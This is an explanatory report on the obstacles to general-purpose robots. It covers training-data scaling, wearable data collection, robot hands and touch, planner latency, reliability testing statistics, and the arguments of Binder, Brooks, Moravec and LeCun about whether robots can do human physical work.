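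The amount of data robots need to learn a new task has fallen quickly. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Five minutes of demonstrations raised this to 83%. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or a zip. Even so, if a robot can get a task roughly right after one example, the remaining demonstrations can go towards making it reliable.

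### Recording people instead of robots

Most of these hours did not come from robots. Teleoperation is slow and needs a robot for every operator. Eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that also appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Generalist instead gives people "data hands", wearable pincers that record their small movements and what they see (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). The pincers make people handle objects roughly as a gripper would. Wearers can also feel the objects directly, so they work faster than someone steering a robot through a headset. Generalist says it used no robot data to pretrain GEN-0 or GEN-1.

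When people record data with wearable devices, the main cost of closing the data gap is their wages. Recording 790 million hours would take about 400,000 people working full time for a year. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $16 billion. This is a large sum but no longer an unrealistic one, since venture capital investment in humanoid robot startups had reached nearly $12 billion for the year by late November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Finding 790 million hours worth recording may be harder, because the thousandth hour of someone packing the same box adds very little. To get more varied recordings, one startup offered free cleaning to any apartment in New York City and put cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps.

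Ordinary video is even cheaper. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image is very hard. *EgoDex* (2025) provides a smaller dataset that includes hand positions, which were tracked as people worked. Its 829 hours of first-person video cover 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks.

*EgoScale* (2026) took this approach much further, with over 20,000 hours of first-person video. The developers first trained a policy to predict people's hand movements, then added about 50 hours of people working in a set-up that matched the robot's and about 4 hours of the robot itself. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, the robot got through 30% of its tasks on average with 1,000 hours of video and 71% with 20,000 hours. That is about nine or ten percentage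 points per doubling, a pace that can continue for only about three more doublings before reaching 100%.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports the same trend with tighter controls. Its developers used five amounts of video, from none to 7,831 hours, and kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations the same. Success on a real robot rose with each increase in video. With 20 attempts at each of four tasks, the difference between one amount and the next could easily be luck, but luck is less likely to explain a consistent rise across all five.

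The survey's main caveat about EgoScale is that its robot hand had 22 degrees of freedom and closely resembled a human one. A three-fingered hand also benefited, but a hand that looks nothing like a person's might benefit less. And video doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Robots practising without supervision would produce training data with the least human effort. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a policy on human demonstrations, let the robot try the task many times, then trained again on the demonstrations and the successful attempts. Across seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 100 hours of robot practice, the extra data typically improved success by 10–20%. The gains then usually levelled off, and in a few cases the policy got worse. Adding a small number of human demonstrations repeatedly helped more than adding ten times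 as much robot data.

This makes sense if the robot mostly succeeds in situations it can already handle, because its successes then contain little that is new. The researchers tried to correct for this by starting new attempts near the places where the robot had failed. When the robot made those attempts, they helped no more than attempts from random starting points. A person's demonstrations from the same points near failures helped more than the same number from random points, because they showed the robot the right action where it had lacked an example.

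The experiments also show how much human work "autonomous" practice can require. The team had hoped to study laundry folding, but switched to folding a sock, then to hanging up an oven mitt, and finally to rigid objects. The same policy did worse over several hundred attempts with the mitt, apparently because handling changed the mitt's shape, and recovered after the mitt was left alone for a few hours. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until someone tied a string to it.

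Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) reports larger gains with a method called RECAP. Robots attempt a task, people step in to correct some of their mistakes, and recordings of both the attempts and the corrections go into the next round of training. The method also estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would typically do in that situation. The policy takes these estimates as an extra input during training, so it can tell good actions from bad ones instead of copying them all. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how much work the robots did in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso.

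RECAP's results are compatible with the earlier finding. Mirchandani and colleagues studied policies that learned one task from scratch, and warned that pretrained policies might behave differently. RECAP starts from a large pretrained model and includes human corrections, which are close to the kind of data that helped most in the earlier experiments. The results so far suggest that robots can improve a skill they already have through practice, provided that someone shows them what to do when they get stuck. These results are weaker evidence that robots can learn new skills alone.

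### Is more data enough?

At a robotics conference in May 2025, six leading researchers formally debated whether data will "solve" robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. The disagreement is narrower than that question suggests. Goldberg expects robots trained purely on data to win eventually, but has doubts about when. On the other side, Black and colleagues write that the variety of the real world "requires more than just scale", and much of their paper is about which data to mix. Generalist takes the boldest position, with a heading in its GEN-0 announcement that reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

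Goldberg instead proposes getting robots into paid work now, by combining learned policies with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. An engineer can calculate the joint angles that will bring a gripper to a given point, or plan a path around an obstacle, without any training data. Such a robot can do paid work while it records data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 robot-years of data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. This approach also answers the "chicken-and-egg problem" that Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, described in Understanding AI: robots must be useful before they can collect data at work, but they need data to become useful.

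The best reply to Goldberg is that sorting parcels only produces data about parcels. If variety matters as much as the π0.5 experiment suggests, a robot may learn less about kitchens from 100 million packages than from 104 homes. Goldberg's list of possible data sources covered teleoperation, simulation, internet video and working robots, but left out wearable devices, which have since been used to collect a dataset more than twice the size of Ambi's. Some of his examples are also going out of date quickly. In the interview that The Robot Report republished in September 2025, he said that no robot could change a light bulb. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's humanoid could usually unscrew one, though it still failed at screwing one in more than half the time.

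Generalist's curves have not flattened, and the data it needs per task has fallen steeply. The strongest objection is that these curves are weak evidence about the last few percent of reliability, which would decide whether a home robot succeeds as a product. Average performance on short tasks can keep rising while robots continue to have accidents in rare situations, which appear only a few times in any dataset. Others in the industry still see a shortage of data. *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that Yao Maoqing of the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot said in July that the supply of data about the physical world was far from adequate. Wang Xiaogang of Ace Robotics added that companies need to design the hardware together with the data collection methods, or the recordings won't transfer well to the robot.

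Nearly everyone quoted in this dispute sells robots, robot models or data, and the companies with the largest datasets also chose the tasks on which they reported success. In a fairer test, outsiders would choose the tasks after pretraining had finished, then compare models trained on 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of data. If the success rate kept rising towards 99.9% with more data, that would suggest Goldberg's engineering is needed only temporarily. More hours of the same recordings would probably add little if the rate levelled off at 90%.

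## Engineering evidence: hands, touch, reaction time and the cost of trials

More training data can improve a robot's control policy, but it can't make the fingers stronger or keep the motors cool. The human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (the separate ways its joints can bend) and some 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Newman notes that a few robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip. But he finds no robot hand that matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny fingertip sensors do not survive heavy use.

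These attributes are hard to combine because the parts they require have to fit in the same space. Every extra joint needs something to move it, and motors small enough to fit inside a finger are weak and heat up quickly. A designer can put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, but cables stretch and wear. Gears make a small motor stronger, but they add friction, which masks light contacts if the controller estimates force from the motor. Soft skin grips well and can hold many sensors, but it wears away, and its wiring has to bend with the joints.

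*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. When the model controlled a dexterous hand, the finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps. The attempt stopped when the hand reached 62 °C, the temperature limit the model had set for itself.

Industry mostly avoids the problem by using simpler hands. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the 1960s and is still the most common robot hand. One German company sells over 1,000 varieties of it. Brooks knows of no jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and lifetime that factories need. When Figure designed its Figure 03 humanoid, it concluded that no touch sensor on the market could withstand real use and developed its own. The new sensor detects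 a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure lists durability as a design goal but doesn't say how many grasps the sensor lasts.

### Does dexterity depend on touch?

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks the humanoid industry is collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited learning. Speech systems, for example, split sound into short frames and frequency bands. Those methods came from telephone engineers, who had to work out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs. Nobody has developed a good way to record a touch, store it, send it to another person and play it back, so nobody knows what a robot should record.

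Brooks's most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use.

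The match experiment doesn't show that a robot needs touch. The woman still lit the match, and a robot that took 28 seconds could be useful for some jobs. She had learned the skill with working fingertips, and one of Brooks's readers objected that a system that never had touch might learn to use other signals instead. But the experiment may understate the problem for robots, because the anaesthetic left her with feeling in the rest of her hand and a sense of force in her muscles, which many robots lack.

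A stronger reply came from Holson's household challenge, which Brooks had cited to support his own view. The Physical Intelligence robots that solved most of it had no force sensors. Holson, who works with Brooks, told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can partly replace them. When the gripper squeezes an object, the object and the gripper's rubber pads change shape, and the policy can infer the force from the camera images. When the robot spread peanut butter, the camera showed the knife bending and the bread giving way.

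This only works if a camera can see the contact. A second arm can sometimes provide a better view. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, a one-armed robot failed to put a flower in a vase because its gripper camera could not see the opening. With a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then inserted the flower. A second arm would not help with Brooks's example of a task that needs touch, which is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and picking out the right object.

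In replies to his readers, Brooks defended a narrower claim, that ordinary cameras alone will not be enough. This is still plausible, and the industry has partly moved towards it. He had criticised Figure for training on video, but the policy in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) also uses fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms. Figure's videos show a robot taking a pill out of an organiser and pushing 5 ml from a syringe, but the company did not publish success rates for these tasks. Figure added the touch sensors and palm cameras together, so it is unclear from the videos how much touch helped. Repeating the tasks with the touch sensors switched off would be a better test of Brooks's argument.

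### Slow planners and fast controllers

A robot also has to react to what it senses in time. Suppose a fingertip moving at speed v meets an object, and the controller takes a time t to respond. The force on the object grows to roughly

F = kvt

where k is the stiffness of the contact, or how much force each extra millimetre of squeezing adds. Let v be 50 millimetres a second and k be 2 newtons per millimetre (both invented values). A delay of one millisecond then allows a force of 0.1 newtons, which is barely noticeable. A delay of 125 milliseconds allows 12.5 newtons, about the weight of a 1.3-kilogram bag, which would crush a strawberry.

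Large models are too slow for this job because each output requires calculations with billions of weights. Developers therefore pair a slow planner with a faster controller. Figure's robots have three layers:

| Layer | Job | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7–9 | 110–140 ms |
| System 1 | Turns sensor readings into target positions for the joints | 200 | 5 ms |
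| System 0 | Carries out the movement and keeps the robot balanced | 1,000 | 1 ms |

The planner's rate comes from Figure's *Helix* (2025), which described the first version of the system. Its planner had 7 billion weights and its policy had 80 million. The planner summarises the goal as a list of numbers and keeps updating that list in shared memory. The policy reads the latest list along with the newest camera images, so it never has to wait for the planner. During training, the engineers gave the policy slightly outdated lists to match the delay on the robot. Helix 02 added the bottom layer, a network with 10 million weights.

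General-purpose models take much longer than Figure's planner. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tasks and 28 minutes on another. These times were roughly nine or more times as long as those of specialised policies. On a physical humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and a single handling trial took over an hour.

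Most simulators hide this delay by pausing while the model computes. The GPT-6 Astra tests also included a simulated apartment where time keeps running. The model watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

Pairing a general model with a fast policy only helps if the two work together closely. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, a fast policy alone succeeded in 7% of attempts. It did no better when GPT-6 Astra set subgoals for it to carry out. When the model reviewed each movement before the robot made it, success rose to 24%. Reviewing four movements at a time gave 26% and used about a third as many tokens. Anthropic found that a policy that could already do a task did somewhat worse under a general model's supervision. Supervision by the strongest models helped on tasks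 the policy could not do alone.

Faster chips and smaller models should shorten the planner's delay, but robots will still need a fast controller to handle contact in the intervals between the planner's decisions. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model had difficulty coordinating finger contacts when it controlled a hand directly.

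### Power, heat and falls

Four-legged robots, among the most mature walking machines, run for about two hours on a charge. Battery life matters less if a robot can recharge quickly. If a robot draws power D while it works and charges at power C, it can work for C/(C + D) of the time, ignoring losses. Figure 03 charges at 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet. If it used 0.5 kilowatts while working (an invented value), it could work 80% of the time, so five robots could do the work of four that never stopped. A bigger battery would allow longer stretches of work without changing that share, but a walking robot has to carry the extra weight. Robots on wheels can carry more, and a factory arm can stay plugged in.

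Heat and contact forces can end a job before the battery runs out. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, one wheeled robot failed both attempts to collect flowers because its torso overheated. Another robot could go into a protective stop if it touched the table while folding thin cloth, and the model could not recover from such faults. In simulation, the model had often succeeded by trying again.

Falls are the main danger to people nearby. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid. These robots have stiff legs and powerful motors, and they keep their balance by moving a leg quickly into place. If the robot falls anyway, a fast-moving metal leg can hit someone. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass, so its leg has eight times the energy at the same speed. If the larger leg also swings through the same angle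 in the same time, it moves twice as fast and has 32 times the energy.

Foam and soft fabric on Figure 03 protect people from pinching, but would protect them much less if the robot fell. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms, which is less likely to topple when it loses power but can't climb stairs or step over clutter. Brooks has a commercial interest in this question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. In a reply to his essay, a commenter speaking for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time needed to produce a robot that could safely work among people in industry. That period ends in autumn 2027.

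### Software problems and hardware problems

A simple way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its policy is to have a person operate it. If the operator can do the task with the same arms, hands and cameras, the body is good enough for that task and the policy needs work. If the operator fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the controls may be clumsy or the operator may lack feedback about force.

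Some apparent hardware limits are software limits. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp objects with one pair of dexterous hands, then succeeded three times out of three when a person supplied the basic grasping movements. The model also failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. But Luo and colleagues describe a training method that achieved 99% success at inserting a USB plug after half an hour of practice on a real robot. The robots and plugs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that precise insertion is possible without new hands.

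Better software could also reduce the delay in planning, choose better camera angles and reduce the load on a motor before it overheats. GPT-6 Astra had no direct measure of the load on the joints it was moving, so a simple load monitor might have prevented some of the stalls. But durable touch sensors, strong fingers that stay cool, longer battery life and legs that are safe in a fall require new parts. A factory can do without most of these hardware improvements by using a fixed arm and a simple gripper, while a general-purpose humanoid in a home would need nearly all of them.

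### Why physical progress is slow to verify

Whether a fix involves software or parts, someone has to test it on a robot. Luo and colleagues compare this with testing software:

| | Software trial | Robot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the outcome | Usually an automatic test or score | Sensors, a person or a trained detector, any of which can be wrong |
| Cost | Computing | Computing, robot time, resets, wear and supervision |
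| Undoing a mistake | Often possible from a saved copy | Possible for the software, but damage may remain |
| Drift | Tools and test sets change | Calibration, objects and hardware change too |
| Reset | Often just a fresh start of the program | May need a person or a separate resetting skill |

The cost per trial matters because making a robot reliable takes many trials. Even 99% reliability per action is too low for the 50-action kitchen job described earlier. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each action can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

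Suppose a developer wants to show that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3/f

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, they take 50 hours, plus time for resets. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours plus resets.

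Few robot studies come close. In one of the best results that Luo and colleagues report, a system called RL-100 succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. That shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 330. The attempts covered eight tasks, so the evidence for any one task is weaker. Trials that share a room, a set of objects or a reset procedure also aren't fully independent, so the real requirement is higher than the formula gives.

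Improvements also become harder to measure as robots get better, which is one reason a robot can take years to become reliable after appearing in a convincing video. A developer needs about 80 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new policy has cut the failure rate from 40% to 20%. Detecting a cut from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each. A team can therefore check in an afternoon whether an early prototype has improved, but may need weeks of robot time to confirm the same proportional improvement in a nearly finished product.

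Automatic failure detectors would save human time, but they aren't accurate enough yet. Luo and colleagues cite a test of 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 fail. The detector would catch 77 failures and wrongly flag 2,277 successes, so a person would still have to check 2,354 recordings.

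Better statistics can reduce the number of trials. Luo and colleagues describe a method that ranks policies with up to 50% fewer hardware tests by concentrating on policies whose performance is hard to tell apart. Simulation and larger fleets also help. Running ten robots at once would cut 50 hours of testing to five. Most trials will probably come from robots in paid work, where every item handled is a trial. Home robots would have to be deployed to get trials this way, but they need trials to become good enough to deploy. Collecting their training data poses the same problem.

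## Arguments that nothing in principle bars robots from physical work

Weak fingers, hot motors and slow planners are engineering problems, and engineers may eventually solve them. A stronger claim is that nothing in principle stops robots from doing the physical work that people do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defends this claim. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with a doctorate in physics, expects robots to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI able to do essentially all remote work. Five arguments support the claim:

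| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | People do physical work with their bodies. A human body, brain included, is a physical system. | Some physical system can do the work, so no law of nature forbids it. |
| Teleoperation | Robots do many tasks when a person controls them. A computer that sent the same commands would get the same result. | For those tasks, the missing part is control. |
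| Prosthesis | People with numb fingers or simple hooks do skilled manual work. | That work doesn't require a healthy human hand, or a robotic copy of one. |
| General intelligence | Doing all remote work takes spatial reasoning, a grasp of how objects move, and the ability to learn. Operating machines takes the same abilities. | An AI able to do all remote work could learn to operate robots. |
| Redesign | Many tasks are hard for robots only because people built the workplace for human hands. People can build workplaces differently. | Many of the hard tasks can disappear. |

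### Human bodies and Moravec's paradox

The existence argument fails only if human bodies do something that no machine could. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that this could be the case if behaviour does not arise entirely from physical law, or if physical law is impossible to simulate on a computer. He found no good evidence for either.

A more practical weakness is that human bodies only prove what muscle and skin can do, and motors and rubber might fall short. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, but the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry only 9, and one of the most advanced five-fingered hands on sale only 4, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The British research agency ARIA is funding possible replacements for today's parts, such as fluid-driven muscles, magnets that replace gears, and a material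 that conducts more electricity the harder it is pressed. The existence argument gives no reason to expect any particular one to work. But robots don't have to combine all the hand's abilities in a single part, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades.

Moravec is better known for Moravec's paradox, which seems to point the other way. It holds that computers do well at much of what people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and badly at much of what people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that programs for pure reasoning did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could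 play chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that moved ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

He explained that evolution made our ancestors' brains very good at seeing and moving because their survival had depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. Because everyone has the older skills, nobody notices how impressive they are. As the roboticist Hebert told Fortune (2026), someone whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without thinking about it.

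Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's age alone can't explain why it is hard for computers. Basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that being better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. He also suggests that such skills look easy because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else, and strong selection leaves little variation. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, for example, while some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others.

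On this basis Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before it automated the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. So far events have followed that order. In August 2026 Binder reported that AI was producing original proofs of long-open problems and that researchers at leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

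The evolutionary explanation predicts that physical skills will be hard to automate, not that automating them is impossible. By Erdil's numbers, a brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to record at one byte each, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. The genome therefore can't specify, connection by connection, how to tie a shoelace. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its learning methods and some instincts, and each person learns the rest. A machine with equally good learning methods could presumably learn it too. But since the leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data, Erdil infers that the brain's learning methods are still better in important ways.

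Moravec proposed a test of whether brains have some essential ability that computers lack. He estimated that the retina's image-processing cells detect edges or motion ten million times a second, and that a computer would need about 100 instructions for each detection, or about a billion a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those cells, so matching it would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. If robots with that much computing power still lacked some human or animal skill, he wrote, scientists would have to look for such an ability.

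Computers have now passed that threshold. Erdil estimates that the brain has about as much processing power as one H100, a data-centre chip, yet robots still fumble with cables. This suggests that robots lacked more than computing power. It is weak evidence that there is some ability computers can never have, because robots have kept improving with more data and better training methods.

The paradox may not be a good guide to difficulty. Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks, and the ones they do discuss make human and machine abilities look like opposites. Computer vision was once a standard example of a skill that is hard for machines, but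 object recognition improved sharply around 2012, thanks to methods whose main ideas dated from the 1980s. A similar jump could happen in robotics, and the paradox doesn't help predict when.

### What a person at the controls can show

Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. More recently, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used the home robot Neo to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Neo's motors and joints are evidently good enough for those chores, even if its software can't do them without an operator.

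In such demonstrations, an operator in a headset often can't feel what the gripper is holding and reacts a fraction of a second late. If the operator can still fold a shirt, folding a shirt doesn't require a sense of touch or split-second decisions. It may still require the robot's own fast controllers, which keep the arm steady between the operator's commands.

But one success under human control doesn't show that the robot could do the job all day. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, finger joints stalled during repeated grasps. Moravec writes that customers in the 1990s rejected mobile robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in corners or fell down stairs. They would forgive a failure only if the robot had first worked for six months.

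Success at a task under remote control also does not show that the robot would be worth its price. Binder acknowledges that remote control used to make sense only where a person could not be present. A nuclear plant will pay a lot for a slow, delicate machine to avoid exposing a worker to radiation, but a hotel will not pay that much to have its beds made.

Binder notes that published recordings of teleoperated robots mostly show light household and tabletop tasks, with few examples of robots using tools or exerting much force. Researchers may not have tried heavier work, or the robots may be unable to do it. Binder argues that this matters little in a factory, where the tool can be attached directly to a strong industrial arm.

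Even where the teleoperation argument succeeds, a robot that can't control itself is missing a great deal. The operator supplies perception, judgement and a lifetime of experience with objects, the same skills that Moravec's paradox concerns.

### Skilled work without good hands

A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers that open and close when the wearer pulls a cable by moving the shoulder or arm. It has essentially no sense of touch, but people with such hooks farm, weld and work in construction. Binder thinks today's robot hands are better than these hooks.

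Numbness isn't a complete barrier either. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can pick up a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. Some people born without arms have learned to paint, shoot arrows and fly planes with their feet or mouths. People wearing mittens, a milder handicap, can still do most chores, though more slowly.

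These cases are good evidence against the claim that robots need human-like hands to do skilled work. They don't show that a robot with a hook could do as well as a person with one. The person also has a human brain, a strong and sensitive arm, and often a healthy second hand for the delicate part of the job. Although the hook has no sensation, the wearer can feel a load through the prosthesis's socket and the pull of the cable.

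Speed is another limit. A robot as slow as the woman with the match in Brooks's example could not catch a falling glass or keep up with a production line.

So the prosthesis argument, like the teleoperation argument, focuses on what controls the hand rather than on the hand itself. If good control is achievable and can make up for a poor hand, robots may need fewer hardware advances than their critics suppose.

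### From remote work to running a robot

Binder's general-intelligence argument begins with remote work, which includes jobs like mechanical engineering and animation that require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how things move. People with these abilities can learn to use an unfamiliar machine, and once they have the controls, they are usually passable within hours and proficient within months. Binder expects an AI with the same abilities to learn at least as easily.

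In a comment on the Inference Magazine article, a reader made a similar point about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI's own research. The reader argued that because people can learn to steer almost any teleoperated robot with a few hours of practice, the resulting AIs should, almost by definition, be able to do so much better. On this view, AI could operate robots without first solving robotics as a research problem.

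Whether the argument works depends on what counts as remote work. Someone at home can steer a teleoperated robot over the internet. If that is remote work, an AI that can do all remote work can operate robots by definition. But then the argument is no basis for predicting that robots will follow soon after AGI, because an AI wouldn't count as AGI until it had learned to control them.

If remote work means only office work, the argument yields a real prediction, but its second premise becomes doubtful. An engineer can spend a week designing a hinge, and an animator a day on two seconds of movement. Neither has to respond within milliseconds when an object starts to slip. The systems that proved hard theorems in 2026 show that an AI can be very good at some kinds of remote work and still be clumsy. Binder accepts that an AI could in theory master programming and paperwork without being able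 to run machines, but doubts that AI will develop that way.

Binder partly answers the problem of speed. A grasp or a fine adjustment takes only a second or two, so robot arms can practise it an enormous number of times, either in a fleet or in simulation. A large model could then decide what to do while a smaller, faster one controlled the fingers, as in Figure's layered system. This is plausible, but it makes the argument less direct, because the AI would need a trained controller as well as general intelligence.

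Another objection is that much of a tradesman's skill is tacit, meaning he can't put it into words, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Binder replies that office work also depends on tacit knowledge, and that an AI able to do all office work must already have some way of acquiring such knowledge. Also, once one copy of an AI has learned a skill, other copies can use it. But a tradesman acquires his tacit knowledge by handling materials, so an AI might need to handle them too.

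### Critics of current methods

Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award in 2018 and now runs the startup AMI Labs, disputes that language models are on course to master the physical world. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he thinks these models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. His main evidence, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do tasks without being trained on them. He thinks predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, unlike most of the physical world.

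As a solution, LeCun proposes a world model that learns physical rules and cause and effect. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that robots should be able to perform actions they were not trained for, using an entirely new kind of AI. So he accepts that robots could do physical work, but disagrees about how to get there.

LeCun's evidence has weakened over the past year. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has used an air fryer with coaching instead of demonstrations, and Generalist's newest model can often copy a short task after seeing it once. The models that control robots also learn from video and recorded movements, so the limits of learning from text alone don't fully apply to them. But neither result comes close to a teenager's ability to learn, and LeCun may be right that matching it will take a different method.

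Brooks's argument that robots are learning from the wrong data, because it leaves out touch, is also about current methods. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). But he expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they won't look like today's machines or like people. He also doubts that robots will get cheaper as quickly as computers did. Robots can't keep shrinking as computer chips can, because they have to be big enough to carry their loads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that machines which lift and move objects might shrink to a quarter of their present size, which would cut their price to about a quarter.

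Criticism of current methods can go out of date when the methods change. Epoch AI cites a well-known 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which predicted which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency, and later systems that learned from data proved them wrong. Brooks and LeCun's objections could likewise be right about today's robots but no longer apply to those of 2030. Their objections do show that proponents of the general-intelligence argument can't simply assume that whatever produces good office workers will also produce good robot operators.

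### Redesigning the work

Binder argues that a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill that can be bolted to its arm, just as programming agents don't need to type on keyboards. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crooked screw from the way it resists turning, and a machine can apply a bead of sealant where a person would have fitted a peel-and-stick gasket. Each of these methods removes a task that needs a skilled hand, leaving only the simpler job of moving parts into position.

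Designers can do the same for installation and repair. Pins can guide a module into place, and the connectors on underwater equipment already suit machines. Factories can build and test whole power rooms before shipping them, so fewer people have to wire equipment in cramped spaces. When a part fails in a data centre or an aircraft, technicians often swap the whole module and repair it later on a bench, where a robot could reach it.

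Someone has to pay for the redesign, though, and the new layout has to stay useful long enough to repay the cost. Decades ago, factories buried wires under their floors for mobile robots to follow, which made navigation easy. But according to Moravec, the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install and fixed the routes, so the robots paid off only in large, exceptionally stable factories. Later robots followed walls and bar codes instead, but many buyers lost interest because every route change required an expensive specialist.

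An AI that could plan routes and reprogram the robots itself would remove much of that expense, but not the cost of replacing existing buildings and machines. Redesign is therefore most promising in new factories, where the owner has to choose a layout anyway. It is much less useful in an old house, and a robot that repairs old equipment has to work with the original design.

### Counting the tasks that need hands

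How much the remaining difficulties matter depends on how much work involves them. Binder estimated this in July 2026 in a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. He discusses the series with Moorhouse in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). His estimate covers only the work needed to produce more robots, computer chips and factories, along with the materials and energy they require, not all jobs in today's economy.

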